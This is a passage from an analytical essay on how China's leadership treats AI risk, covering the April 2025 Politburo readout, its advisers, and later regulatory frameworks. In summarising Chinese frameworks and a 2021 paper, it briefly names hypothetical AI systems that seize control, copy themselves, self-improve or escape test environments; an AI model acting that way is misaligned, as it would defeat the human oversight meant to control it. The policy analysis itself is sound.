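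Researchers could test the theory on the 2013 reform resolution, which has more than a decade of results. Readers who know the genre but have not studied the outcomes would label each passage as central, performative or truistic, and others would check which passages led to laws, budgets or new agencies. If the performative and truistic passages led to action about as often as the central ones, the labels would be worthless. If they rarely did, sceptics could apply the same method to task 51. Until then, the theory is a reasonable warning against taking solemn language at face value, but it cannot establish that the leaders are indifferent.

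### Safety supervision as a growth policy

Zhang and Li (2025), two researchers at the Institute of Industrial Economics of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, offer another reading of the clause. Their article, *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*, opened a university journal's section on the plenum. It justifies the new system as an unavoidable response to the risks of AI, a way to modernise the state's capacity to govern, and a first step in removing institutional obstacles and releasing new sources of economic growth.

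Regulation can help growth if companies are holding back because they do not know what the authorities will allow. For example, a hospital might not buy a diagnostic system until it knows who is liable for the system's mistakes, so clear rules would increase sales. Zhang and Li want "responsible" regulation whose goal is to empower human society. The government would lead, with help from markets and professional communities, and would use laws, policies and technical standards. Zhang and Li also list "state competition" among their key words.

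The article gives some support to the boilerplate reading, since it shows that a Chinese economist can interpret a clause about safety as industrial policy. But it is an academic interpretation, and the authors put risk first among their reasons. People who sincerely wanted stricter supervision would also have good reason to promote its economic benefits, since most Chinese officials have to deliver growth. The growth argument is therefore about as likely to come from someone worried about AI as from someone who is not.

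Zhang and Li show more clearly how little the explainers had settled. Writing in support of the new system six months after the plenum, they end by urging the government to specify the scope of regulation, the technical requirements and the principles that nobody may breach.

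## What the April 2025 readout added to earlier statements

The Politburo met to study AI about three months after Zhang and Li urged the government to define what the new supervision would cover. Xi did not say what it would cover, at least in the remarks Xinhua published, but he described the risks of AI in stronger words than before. Whether he had changed his mind depends on how this compares with what he and the party had said about AI risk since 2018.

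### The readout from headline to last paragraph

Xinhua's headline contains three instructions: persist in self-reliance, put applications first, and promote the "healthy and orderly" development of AI. It doesn't mention safety or risk. The closest word is "orderly", which was added since the Politburo's first AI session. The headline of that session's readout, as translated in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), has only "healthy development".

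The official topic changed more. In October 2018 the Politburo studied "the current status and trends of AI development". In April 2025 it studied how to strengthen both the development and the *jianguan* of AI. The plenum clause used the same word, which Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025) translates this time as "regulation". DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, asked eight specialists to comment on the session, and none remarked on the new topic. The change deserves attention because the leadership chooses a study session's topic and Xinhua's editors cannot trim it.

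The body of the readout has eight paragraphs. The table gives each one's length in Chinese characters, counting punctuation but not the dateline. The counts use the Chinese original that CSIS printed beside its translation, *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*.

| Paragraph | Subject | Characters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The topic, and a one-sentence summary of Xi's line | 131 | 13% |
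| 2 | Zheng Nanning's lecture and the discussion | 52 | 5% |
| 3 | Why AI matters, and China's progress and weaknesses | 206 | 20% |
| 4 | Basic research, chips and basic software | 125 | 12% |
| 5 | Applications, industry, data and computing power | 135 | 13% |
| 6 | Policy support, education and talent | 138 | 14% |
| 7 | Risk and safety | 110 | 11% |
| 8 | International cooperation | 121 | 12% |

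The safety paragraph is the shortest of the six that report Xi's speech:

110 ÷ 1,018 = 10.8 per cent of the text

The three paragraphs on technology, industry and policy support come to 39 per cent. The safety share is a minimum because Xi also mentioned safety elsewhere, asking for AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair" direction in the opening summary and for better supervision in paragraph 3.

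In the readout's third paragraph, Xi credited the party with a leap in China's AI strength, then admitted "shortcomings and weaknesses" in basic theory and core technologies. DigiChina directed its readers to the English version of Xinhua's text by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). That version omits the admission, so its readers saw Xi tell officials to face "disparities" without learning what they were.

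He also told officials to "improve" (完善) the mechanisms for supervising AI. The Third Plenum Resolution had used "establish" (建立) nine months earlier. If the two verbs keep the meanings they seemed to have in the Resolution, Xi was talking about supervision that already existed, such as the CAC's rules on generative AI. He did not mention the Third Plenum in any of the published remarks, so the readout is weak evidence that the Politburo was following up the plenum clause.

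On chips and basic software, Xi wanted a concentrated national effort to build systems that are "independent and controllable" (自主可控). On applications, he listed China's advantages as plentiful data, a complete range of industries, many places to use AI and a huge market. He wanted companies to lead in joining research to industry. *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*, published in the newsletter Geopolitechs, describes this as significant because China had long relied on universities and state institutes for its research, and top leaders had never before explicitly endorsed having companies lead. Xi also promised support, including tax policy, government purchasing, access to public facilities and AI teaching at every stage of school.

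In the first of the safety paragraph's two sentences, Xi said that AI brings unprecedented opportunities for development and unprecedented risks and challenges. In the second, he told officials to understand how AI is developing, speed up work on laws, policies, application rules and ethical norms, and build systems for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI would be "safe, reliable and controllable".

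The last paragraph of the April 2025 readout is about diplomacy. It covers AI as an "international public good", help for developing countries, and a global governance framework. The 2018 readout had nothing like it, and ChinaTalk's anonymous writer called it the one "wholly novel component" of the 2025 text.

### The same number of words as in 2018

Wagner and Zhou of Concordia AI pointed out that an entire paragraph on safety is unusual in a document of this rank, which often gives the subject a sentence or two. The 2018 readout gave it two sentences, near the end of a long paragraph about schools, hospitals, elderly care and smart cities. In them, Xi asked officials to analyse and prevent potential risks and to establish laws and ethical principles for AI.

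Those two sentences are 75 words long in DigiChina's English translation, and the 2025 safety paragraph is 74 words long in CSET's. Translators differ in how many words they use, so the match is partly chance, but the passage did not get much longer. Its share of the readout rose from between 6 and 7 per cent to nearly 11 per cent because the whole readout shrank from more than 1,100 words to about 700.

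The separate paragraph still matters a little, because officials looking for instructions on AI safety could now find them in one place. But each paragraph of the 2025 readout covers a single theme, so editors would have given safety its own paragraph whether or not the speaker had become more worried. The paragraph's content is better evidence of his concern than the fact that it stands alone.

### The earlier statements

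Most of what Xi said about safety in 2025 had already appeared in official texts. Four earlier statements are useful for comparison, in addition to the 2018 session, the plenum clause and the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023.

In January 2019 Xi spoke to provincial and ministerial leaders at the Central Party School about preventing major risks. CSIS translated the summary of the speech under the title *Improve Prevention and Control Capabilities, Focus on Preventing and Resolving Major Risks*. No contributor to the DigiChina forum mentioned this speech, though it contains the closest precedent in Xi's own words for two of the 2025 phrases.

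In September 2021 an expert committee on AI governance issued about 24 articles of ethical norms, which AGORA, an online collection of AI policies, reproduces in *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In April 2023 the Politburo mentioned general AI and its risks at its regular meeting on the economy. In July 2024, less than two weeks before the Third Plenum, the World AI Conference in Shanghai issued the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024). According to *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* (Cai, 2024), the drafters meant the declaration to extend and implement the Initiative's principles.

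| Phrase in April 2025 | Nearest precedents | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| "Unprecedented" risks and challenges | April 2023 Politburo meeting: guard against the risks of general AI. Shanghai Declaration: "unprecedented challenges" | Xi himself using the word for AI risk |
| Technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Xi in January 2019: an early-warning and monitoring system for science and technology. 2021 norms: all three elements, in separate articles | The three joined in one request from Xi, about AI specifically |
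| Faster laws and ethical norms | 2018 session: establish laws and ethical principles. Xi in January 2019: speed up legislation on AI | Rules for applications added to the list, and haste extended to ethics |
| "Safe, reliable and controllable" | 2018 session: the same phrase. October 2023 Initiative: AI always under human control | Nothing |
| Supervision in the title of the session | Plenum clause, July 2024 | Supervision made half of the topic |

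### "Unprecedented"

Wagner and Zhou wrote that China's leadership had never before called AI risks unprecedented, and no earlier use of the word by Xi or the Politburo has come to light. But the idea was already acceptable in an official Chinese setting, since the opening paragraph of the Shanghai Declaration refers to "unprecedented challenges, especially in terms of safety and ethics". The safety concerns that the declaration singles out are data security and privacy, so the word had already been used alongside fairly ordinary harms.

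Xi's sentence also pairs opportunities with risks, calling the opportunities 前所未有 (literally "never before had") and the risks 前所未遇 ("never before encountered"). Most translators wrote "unprecedented" for both. Chinese official prose favours such pairs, and a strong adjective for the opportunities would need one of similar strength for the risks, so the force of the wording may be partly stylistic. The wording is still meaningful, since Xi could have called the opportunities unprecedented and the risks merely new.

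Strong language about risk is also normal for Xi. In the January 2019 speech he told officials to be on high alert for "black swans" (unexpected shocks) and to guard against "gray rhinos" (large, obvious dangers that people ignore). Technology was only one of the seven fields he covered, which included the economy, ideology and party discipline. The 2025 sentence is similar in tone to that speech, but it is clearly stronger than the 2018 study session's reference to "potential risks."

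The April 2023 statement is hard to compare with the 2025 readout because its strength depends on the translation. The Politburo's one sentence on AI followed a passage on electric cars and charging stations. In China Daily's *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023), the leaders call for "high alert against risks". ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance* translates the phrase as "prioritizing risk prevention". Jiang and Feng, of the South China Morning Post, give the mildest version, that China must "take risk prevention into account". The increase in concern by 2025 therefore looks small if an analyst starts from China Daily's wording, and larger from Jiang and Feng's.

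That sentence was also more specific than the 2025 readout about which kind of AI worried the leaders. All three versions refer to general AI, and Jiang and Feng reported that the term had never before appeared in a Politburo statement. Two years later, Xi used a stronger adjective but did not name a specific technology.

### Monitoring, warning and response

The request for monitoring, early warning and emergency response is the most concrete part of the readout's safety paragraph. Singer took it as a sign of "imminent regulatory action". Wagner and Zhou agreed that the exact phrase was new but traced similar mechanisms to the 2021 norms and the revised National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025.

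The norms do contain all the parts. Under Article 8, managers should monitor and evaluate risks systematically and set up an effective early-warning mechanism. Under Article 17, suppliers should work out emergency mechanisms, monitor their systems and be ready to help the authorities intervene. Xi's closing call for a governance framework with broad consensus also resembles Article 9, on governance "frameworks, standards and norms with broad consensus".

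In 2021, Article 8 concerned the "ethical risks" of AI, and the committee said it had considered public concerns about privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness. CSET's translators, in *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), noted that the document had no means of enforcement and no punishments. The idea gained authority when it went from a committee's advice to a request from Xi, the head of the party, but the phrase's origin is no reason to think that he had catastrophe in mind.

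In a January 2019 speech, Xi asked officials to speed up an early-warning and monitoring system for "science and technology security". In the same passage he called for better national laboratories, less duplication of research and quicker progress on China's weak points, so by security he probably meant, in large part, protecting China's own research from foreign pressure. The Resolution has a similar provision in task 14, well away from the AI safety clause. By 2025 Xi wanted the system to keep AI itself safe, reliable and controllable. This change of purpose is better evidence of concern about AI than the vocabulary, which officials had used for years.

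The ChinaTalk writer thought Xi's phrase was closest to more recent documents, which the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) had circulated at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. CnAISDA is China's new counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. One of the documents proposed "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. If Xi's staff took the phrase from these documents, the endorsement reading would be much stronger.

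But the two texts share little more than "early warning", a phrase Xi had used in 2019 and the ethics committee in 2021. The writer compared the 2025 phrase only with the plenum clause and an older call for forward-looking prevention, both of which are vaguer. The resemblance is much less striking once the comparison includes the 2019 speech and the committee's norms.

### Two phrases that had hardly changed

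The 2018 and 2025 texts use the same Chinese phrase, 安全、可靠、可控, but its English translations differ. DigiChina translated it in the 2018 readout as "secure, reliable, and controllable", while CSET and most of the commentators wrote "safe" or "safety" in 2025. An English reader comparing them might think that China had moved from security to safety. DigiChina's editor, Graham Webster, pointed out in a note to the forum that the Chinese had not changed.

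Xi's 2025 wording on human control was if anything weaker than the Initiative's. He called for AI to be "controllable", which is vaguer than the right in the 2021 norms to shut down an AI system at any time. Three paragraphs earlier, he had used the same word for chips and software that foreigners cannot cut off.

Xi had also given the instruction to hurry with laws before, in January 2019, when he told officials to speed up legislation on AI, gene editing, driverless cars, drones and service robots. When a leader repeats such an instruction after six years, either officials have not carried it out or it has become a stock phrase. Based on the 2025 text alone, it was reasonable for Singer to expect rules soon, but the 2019 speech should have made him less confident.

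### What the commentators took from it

In the DigiChina forum, Singer called the speech Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns to date. That is true of the size of the risks, but Xi had been more direct about their nature in the Initiative, where he addressed human control. Singer also thought the speech lent credibility to CnAISDA and concluded that China's safety movement was gaining momentum at home.

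Wagner and Zhou had nearly the same facts and were more cautious. They could not tell whether the speech would make anything happen sooner, because the agencies that write standards already had detailed work plans. Their conclusion that Xi drew more attention to existing priorities fits the precedents better than Singer's does. Like Ng, they work with Concordia AI and would have had an interest in finding more in the speech.

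Toner based her case for continuity on what the readout omitted as well as what it repeated. She noted that it does not mention generative AI, large language models, reasoning models, agents or general-purpose AI, all of which had become important since 2018. Nor does it mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks. She thought the choice of Zheng Nanning, an older specialist in computer vision, fitted the same pattern. She allowed that the leaders might not want to emphasise the newer issues to an outside audience.

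Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, read the session as confirmation that China intends to compete through adoption rather than race to AGI. She linked this to the "Four Orientations" (四个面向), a principle Xi introduced in 2020 under which economic value should guide research priorities. She said relatively little about risk. She thought the phrase "beneficial, safe, and fair" reflected China's wish to share technology and governance expertise with poorer countries, and echoed the Politburo's call after ChatGPT's release to balance development and governance.

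Triolo did use the word "existential" in his comment, but to describe the threat he thought Beijing saw in falling behind on AI. The American policies he had in mind included the planned AI Diffusion Framework, which would have limited other countries' access to advanced AI computing power. Sinocism linked the readout's final paragraph to the same framework, calling Xi's offer to developing countries a smart response to a rule that sorted the world into three tiers. Bishop's other highlights were that the session was bad news for the American chipmaker Nvidia and good news for its Chinese rival Huawei, and that Xi wanted AI to spread through the economy much faster. He translated the safety paragraph in full but did not highlight it.

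The consultancy Trivium China gave regulation one of five bullet points in *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025). It mainly told clients that a wave of government money was coming and that local officials, afraid of missing out, would waste some of it on weak local companies. It also observed that no other science and technology subject had received two study sessions.

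These readings conflict less than they appear to. Bishop and Trivium were writing for people who wanted to know what the session meant for companies, and a safety paragraph without a named agency or a deadline gave them little to act on. Their silence on safety is weak evidence about what the Politburo thought, but it does show that people who know party documents well could read this one without seeing it as a sign of alarm.

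Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute, an American research centre on relations with China, thought policymakers were tacitly in favour of AGI, provided that whatever people ended up calling AGI was economically useful and had "basic safety mechanisms". Some foreigners had assumed that the party would avoid AGI because it could not tolerate something uncontrollable. On her reading, the safety paragraph sets a condition for going faster, which explains why the leaders would want monitoring and chips in the same speech. It does not settle how worried they were, since a government could hold that view while taking the dangers very seriously or while hardly thinking about them.

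### What a readout without a scenario can show

Xi did not describe any specific risks. China's rules at the time mostly dealt with political content, privacy and bias, but standards bodies and national security experts increasingly referred to advanced risks, including existential ones. Wagner and Zhou therefore thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that such risks were on the session's agenda.

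The measures that Xi asked for do little to clarify which risks he had in mind. Zhuang had also used the term "emergency response" for dealing with leaked data and fake information, so it need not mean preparing for a sudden disaster, although it sounds that way. The first item in Xi's list, 技术监测, can be translated in two ways. CSET, CSIS and Concordia AI chose "technology monitoring", which suggests keeping watch on what AI becomes able to do. Singer and Bishop chose "technical monitoring", which could mean using software to scan for banned content. A system for testing whether a new model can help someone build a weapon would fit the first translation much better than the second.

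Toner's list of omissions seems at first to favour the boilerplate reading. Some earlier official accounts were more specific about AI. In 2018 Xinhua reported Xi's remarks on deep learning and autonomous operation, and in 2023 the Politburo named general AI. These examples weaken a reply that defenders of the endorsement reading might make, that readouts are always general.

Xi did not mention AGI or loss of control, but this does not show that the Politburo was indifferent to them, because he was equally vague about the technologies he wanted to promote. DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, had impressed the world with its language models that winter, and several of the commentators thought its success had helped to prompt the session. Xi mentioned neither the company nor language models, yet nobody concludes from this that the Politburo was indifferent to language models.

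Adding up the details that point the other way requires some caution as well. Suppose an analyst thinks that "unprecedented" is 1.5 times as likely from leaders who fear catastrophe as from leaders who do not, the separate paragraph also 1.5 times, and the three-part system 1.3 times. Multiplying gives:

1.5 × 1.5 × 1.3 ≈ 2.9

The three details are not independent, so multiplying them together to get odds of almost three to one overstates the evidence. The same people drafted all three for the same short passage, and once they had decided to give risk its own paragraph, they needed something to put in it. A combined figure between 1.5 and 2 would be easier to defend.

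The readout shows that by April 2025 Xi wanted officials to regard AI as a source of serious risk and to build a system for detecting and responding to problems. It gave officials who already favoured stricter supervision a sentence of Xi's to quote. The plenum clause had been less useful to them because it did not say how serious the risks were or list any measures.

The April 2025 readout would have been far stronger evidence for the endorsement reading if Xi had named loss of control, as he did in July 2026. From the text, the Politburo could have discussed AI systems escaping human control, or only fraud, deepfakes and factory robots. Because the lecture and discussion are unpublished, analysts have turned to what is known about the people who advise the leadership.

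## Who briefs the leadership on AI, and what that shows

Zheng Nanning probably did not write his April 2025 lecture to the Politburo alone. Party offices choose the subject and speaker of a study session and vet the script, so an expert's published opinions may not match what he told the leaders.

### How officials prepare a lecture

A study session topic can come from a Politburo member responsible for that policy area, from the party's General Office, or from one of its policy bodies. Gore presumes the general secretary makes the final choice, and Hart (2021), in *The CCP's Shifting Priorities*, thinks Xi probably has a veto. The Central Policy Research Office, the party's think tank, then works with ministries to find a lecturer.

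The Chinese magazine Xiaokang interviewed General Office staff and participants in 2007, and Tanaka (2007) summarised its findings in Japanese. Ministries set up a group to prepare each study session lecture. Sometimes they set up competing groups so that officials can choose the better lecture and keep a substitute. The speaker need not have written the text. Preparation usually takes about three months, and two party offices approve the final script.

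Lecturers' own recollections are similar. Qin Yaqing, a scholar of international relations, said that a 45-minute talk in 2004 took four months' work and several mock seminars. According to an anonymous writer in ChinaTalk, a professor who lectured on historical materialism in 2013 needed more than three months to prepare, and there can be three dress rehearsals. China Digital Times relays a secondhand story in which officials also told lecturers what they could not say.

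Based on this preparation, the ChinaTalk writer thinks sessions mostly broadcast the leader's existing views, since party officials pick an expert who will say what the leader expects. Xi's share of the time also suggests this. Gore estimates that Xi needed almost half an hour to read his speech at a 2015 session, instead of the usual 10 minutes.

Some lecturers do more than repeat the official line. Zhang Li, an education official who lectured in 2006, believed he had influenced policy. He remembered a heated discussion of rural schools, after which the government raised subsidies for poor rural students. That was under Hu Jintao, and Gore thinks the sessions have become less about learning since then. Zheng made policy recommendations in 2025, as lecturers often do, but Xinhua did not report what they were.

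### Sessions that came before action

The ChinaTalk writer gives two examples of study sessions that came before action. The Politburo studied blockchain in October 2019, and the industry ministry quoted that session in its June 2021 guidance. The Politburo studied the "governance of military affairs" in July 2023, and a wave of purges followed. Nine generals lost their posts that December, and more officers were purged in 2024.

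Neither example shows that the session caused what followed. Ministries cite Xi's speeches whenever they can, and the blockchain guidance came 20 months after the speech it cited. Xi's dissatisfaction with the armed forces may have led to both the military session and the purges. The writer also chose both cases because something followed the session. Hart counts about eight sessions a year, so some would precede a new policy by coincidence.

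The first AI session fits the usual pattern better. It came 15 months after the national AI plan of July 2017, and the ChinaTalk writer presumes that it told officials how to interpret the plan. The second session's timing supports the common view that DeepSeek prompted it. The writer points out that preparations begun in January 2025 would have led to a lecture in April. If DeepSeek was the prompt, the leaders called the session because of a Chinese success, though officials could still have added risk to the agenda.

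### Gao Wen before and after his lecture

Gao Wen, who gave the 2018 lecture, is a Peking University professor and directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which has ties to the military. The main evidence that he fears advanced AI is a paper he wrote with six others, *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2021). They traced the danger to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a machine consciousness that people cannot control. Sheehan quotes their warning about an AGI that keeps improving itself until it far surpasses humans. They wrote that without sufficient countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic".

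Sheehan treated the paper as an early sign that some of China's most influential scientists were thinking about catastrophe. It is much weaker evidence about the Politburo, because it came out more than two years after Gao's 2018 lecture and so cannot be the reason he was chosen to give it.

It is also unclear how much of the paper reflects Gao's own thinking, since he is listed last of its seven authors. Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* discusses it as part of the record of another author, Huang Tiejun, and finds the paper rather muddled. Its authors propose evolutionary algorithms as a way to give AI human values, but in the next paragraph they call this extremely difficult and say that only emulating a whole human brain would work. The journal, which belongs to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, printed the paper in a section on AI safety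 and "independent and controllable" (自主可控) development, so its editors grouped AI safety with self-reliance.

Gao's later statements are calmer. At the World AI Conference in July 2024 he described AGI as a distant possibility, while Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory argued that research urgently needed to shift towards safety. In February 2025 Gao published a long article in the People's Daily on seizing AI's "historic opportunity". Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) reprinted it that May as optional reading for staff and students, in a pack where Xi's readout was compulsory.

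Both texts use the term 强人工智能 ("strong AI"), which the 2021 authors translated as AGI and described as a source of major danger to humanity. In 2025 Gao wrote that whoever first achieved a breakthrough in strong AI would control future development. He addressed risk only in the last of his six recommendations, where he named data security, algorithmic discrimination, privacy and intellectual property, and called for research on controlling the risks of large models.

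According to the Logogram writer, Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting party guidelines and sometimes repeat a message on instruction, but have considerable freedom on questions the leadership has not settled. The journal paper is therefore probably the better guide to what its authors thought. The newspaper article, which Gao wrote as a commentary on Xi's statements, shows more about what the party wanted its members to read two months before the second session.

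### Zheng Nanning and the case for indifference

Zheng's main field is computer vision, which teaches machines to interpret images, and he has increasingly worked on robotics. He is a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, where he helped set up one of China's first undergraduate degrees in AI. According to the ChinaTalk writer, he has called AI a double-edged sword, recalled that people have caused disasters with technology, and wanted philosophers and lawyers to help deal with the risks. Many senior scientists who have never worried about losing control of AI would say the same.

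Toner argued in DigiChina's forum that the Politburo had no special interest in the newer kinds of AI, based partly on the choice of Zheng as speaker. After DeepSeek, an expert on language models would have been the obvious choice, and China had plenty of them. But if a team wrote the lecture, Zheng's speciality is weak evidence of what it contained.

A stronger objection is that on 29 April, four days after the session, Xi visited a Shanghai incubator for companies that build large models. According to Xinhua's report, which the Beijing Institute of Technology pack includes, he watched product demonstrations and joined a discussion among young researchers on "the autonomous evolution of next-generation agents". So the reason for choosing Zheng was not that Xi lacked interest in large models or agents.

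However, the visit does not support the endorsement reading. AI agents that improve themselves are close to the centre of both Western fears about loss of control and the 2021 paper's warning. But in the remarks Xinhua published, Xi told the researchers that AI was a cause for the young and urged them to serve their country. He asked for "safe and reliable" products while looking at smart glasses and toys.

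### Bengio, Hinton and the experts Xi chose

The ChinaTalk writer reached the opposite conclusion to Toner's. Both experts who had briefed the Politburo on AI had spoken about its risks, and Xi had sent Yao a letter of high praise. The writer therefore likened Xi's chosen experts more to Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneers who now warn of catastrophe, than to Yann LeCun, another pioneer, who dismisses such warnings.

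The comparison fits Yao. He won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, spent 30 years at American universities and returned to China in 2004, where he has trained many of its leading computer scientists. In October 2023 he co-wrote a paper with Hinton and Bengio that warned of large-scale loss of life and even human extinction. But Xi had ample reason to praise him apart from that paper, because an eminent scientist who gave up an American career to teach in China is an example Xi would want others to follow. The letter does suggest that Yao was still in official favour despite his warnings.

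Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar of technology policy, signed the same paper. He has lectured to the Politburo three times, most recently in November 2019 on emergency management, but never on AI. He also chaired the committee behind the 2021 ethical norms, so of the four experts he is the most plausible source of Xi's request for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. But these terms are familiar enough that Xi's staff could have found them without him, and if Xue did pass anything on, it may have been a method for managing problems but not his fear of extinction.

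Gao and Zheng, the two who lectured on AI, fit the comparison less well. Neither has campaigned publicly about catastrophic risk as Bengio and Hinton have, and Gao's view of AGI in 2024 was closer to LeCun's.

The party also usually picks the same type of lecturer for technical subjects. Gore's list has four science and technology sessions between 2017 and 2020, on big data, AI, blockchain and quantum technology, and each lecturer was a senior academic and a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences or the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Zheng is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The Politburo would very likely have invited someone like him even if it had wanted a lecture on AI for purely industrial reasons.

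A distinguished career can support several theories about why someone was chosen. The ChinaTalk writer found that Zheng matched Xi's interests in surveillance, industrial robots, talent training and physical fitness, while Toner considered only Zheng's field of research. By the odds test, Zheng's selection is weak evidence for choosing between the endorsement and boilerplate readings.

### How "public good" reached Xi's speech

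Singer's evidence for the scientists' influence is the phrase "public good". Economists use it for something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily be shut out of, such as a published weather forecast. In July 2024 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a group of policy advisers, with Xue as lead author, released a report that applied the idea to AI safety. They wanted governments to pay for risk assessment tools and libraries of safety resources and to share them through an international network of institutes.

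The phrase appeared again later in 2024 in the Venice statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Xue was in that group too. In April 2025 Xi said AI could be an "international public good" that benefits mankind.

| Text | Subject of the phrase | Adjective |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai report, July 2024 | AI safety | Global |
| Venice statement, 2024 | AI safety | Global |
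| Xinhua's Chinese readout, April 2025 | AI | International (国际) |
| Xinhua's English report, April 2025 | AI | Global |

Singer wrote in the DigiChina forum that Xi's wording was "directly borrowed" from international statements such as the one from Venice. He saw this as a narrow path towards shared norms, because it suggested that China could absorb concepts developed abroad. The Shanghai report weakens that argument, because if Xi's staff did borrow the phrase, they could have taken it from a Chinese laboratory's report.

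The ChinaTalk writer thought some influence plausible but raised two objections. The first was that Xi applied the phrase to something different. The scientists meant that reducing AI's dangers protects every country, since an accident or attack can cross borders. Xi was talking about the benefits of AI itself, in a paragraph about helping developing countries acquire it. The writer thought Xi wanted common rules that would help Chinese AI spread and prevent a backlash against it.

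The second objection is that Xinhua's English report mistranslated "international" as "global". "Global" suggests the world as a whole, while "international" describes dealings between states, which can favour some partners over others. On what the writer calls a cynical reading, Xi was offering a good deal to countries that work with China.

The change of subject is the more serious objection. "International public good" was already a stock term of Chinese diplomacy, and Xi had used it for the Belt and Road in his report to the 2022 party congress, so he may have said "international" out of habit. Kevin Neville, a writer and researcher in the DigiChina forum, also thought the phrase fitted China's broader diplomacy. But the phrase's earlier use also makes it less likely that Xi's staff borrowed anything from the scientists.

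Even if Xi's drafters borrowed the scientists' phrase, that would do little to support reading his words as an endorsement, because they would have kept "public good" and dropped "safety".

### Why access is weak evidence of belief

Scientists in China who fear catastrophic AI risk can reach policymakers. Sheehan points out that professors there often have more influence on policy than their American counterparts, because they fill the government's advisory bodies and officials consult them on new rules. The Logogram writer adds that leading scientists make many of these warnings in Chinese, to Chinese audiences, so the warnings are unlikely to be staged for foreigners. Someone in the leadership has very likely heard their argument.

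China's leaders may not accept every argument they hear, and they hear competing ones. Sheehan reports that they worry at least as much about falling further behind the United States as about AI risk, and advisers who share that worry also have access to them. Gao himself argued for moving quickly in the People's Daily. Outsiders know who a few of the Politburo's advisers are, but almost nothing about what the others tell it or whom Xi believes.

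Leaders also give scientists access for reasons unrelated to the scientists' views on risk, such as prestige, patriotism or expertise in chips and robots. Even a leadership indifferent to the risk of losing control of AI would honour Yao, the country's most respected computer scientist, and seek advice from Xue, a leading scholar of technology policy.

The briefings would be stronger evidence if the leaders had asked these scientists specifically about loss of control, or had given them the authority to delay a dangerous model. No such request is public. Several of the scientists help lead CnAISDA, so the powers the state gives it are better evidence than the choice of who briefs the leadership.

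## What the Chinese state did after each text

Generative AI services in China already had to pass the CAC's checks before launch, so the country's leaders did not need a new law to act on a fear of catastrophe.

The endorsement reading predicts that after July 2024, and more clearly after April 2025, the state would impose binding duties on developers of the most advanced models and give some body the power to test those models and delay their release. The boilerplate reading predicts adoption targets, industry funding and more content rules. Documents with "safety" in the title fit both readings, so they are weak evidence unless they are binding. On the middle view, that the leaders were emphasising old priorities, content and cybersecurity rules would keep growing, and extreme risks would slowly enter the advisory texts that accompany them.

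Inaction is harder to interpret than action. A government worried about AI risk might still hold back because it feared handing the lead to the United States, or because nobody yet knew how to run the tests well.

| Date | Measure | Issuer | Does it bind developers? | Catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | TC260 | No | Weapons; AI seizing control |
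| Feb 2025 | Launch of CnAISDA | Network of research bodies | No | Its main subject |
| Feb 2025 | National Emergency Response Plan | Central Committee and State Council | No, it directs officials | Lists AI security incidents |
| Spring 2025 | Generative AI safety standards | Market regulator; CAC enforces | Yes, through filing | No |
| Aug 2025 | "AI Plus" plan | State Council | No, it directs officials | No |
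| Sept 2025 | Framework 2.0 | TC260 and the national computer emergency centre | No | Weapons; loss of control |
| Oct 2025 | Amended Cybersecurity Law | Legislature | No new duties on AI | No |
| Apr 2026 | Ethics review measures | Industry ministry and nine other bodies | Yes | Extra review of some high-risk projects |
| May 2026 | Policy on AI agents | CAC, planning agency, industry ministry | Yes, in general terms | "Operational loss of control" |
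| Sept 2026 | Framework 3.0 | TC260 | No | As before, plus self-improving AI |
| Oct 2026 | Draft export controls on AI | Commerce and science ministries | Registration only, so far | Self-replication; escape from test environments |

### The first framework

TC260 published version 1.0 of its framework seven weeks after Xinhua released the Resolution. Colville of China Media Project linked the framework to the supervision system the plenum had promised, but described it as a roadmap or even a wishlist. TC260 itself traced the framework to the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative.

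The framework covers almost every sense of *anquan*. TC260 listed as risks AI that acquires resources on its own, copies itself and tries to seize control from humans, and AI that makes it easier for amateurs to design or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also listed foreign restrictions on chip exports, and generated content that threatens "ideological security".

The remedies suggest that the drafters had thought more about weapons than about AI seizing control. For weapons, TC260 told developers to keep sensitive data about them out of training and to trace how customers use a system. AI seizing control comes last among the "ethical risks", and the technical remedies for that group are to screen data and outputs for discrimination and to have emergency controls for AI in sensitive sectors. Neither would do much about a system that copies itself. TC260 also proposed a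 register of systems whose computing power passes "a certain threshold", but gave no number.

TC260 is a committee of technical experts who read the foreign literature, so it would probably have mentioned loss of control whatever the Politburo thought. It had probably also begun work on the framework before the plenum met. The framework is therefore good evidence that Chinese specialists could discuss loss of control in an official document, but only mild evidence of the leaders' views.

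### A safety institute that does not test

CnAISDA's launch in February 2025 looked like one of the signs Sheehan had told observers to watch for after the Third Plenum. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews to describe it.

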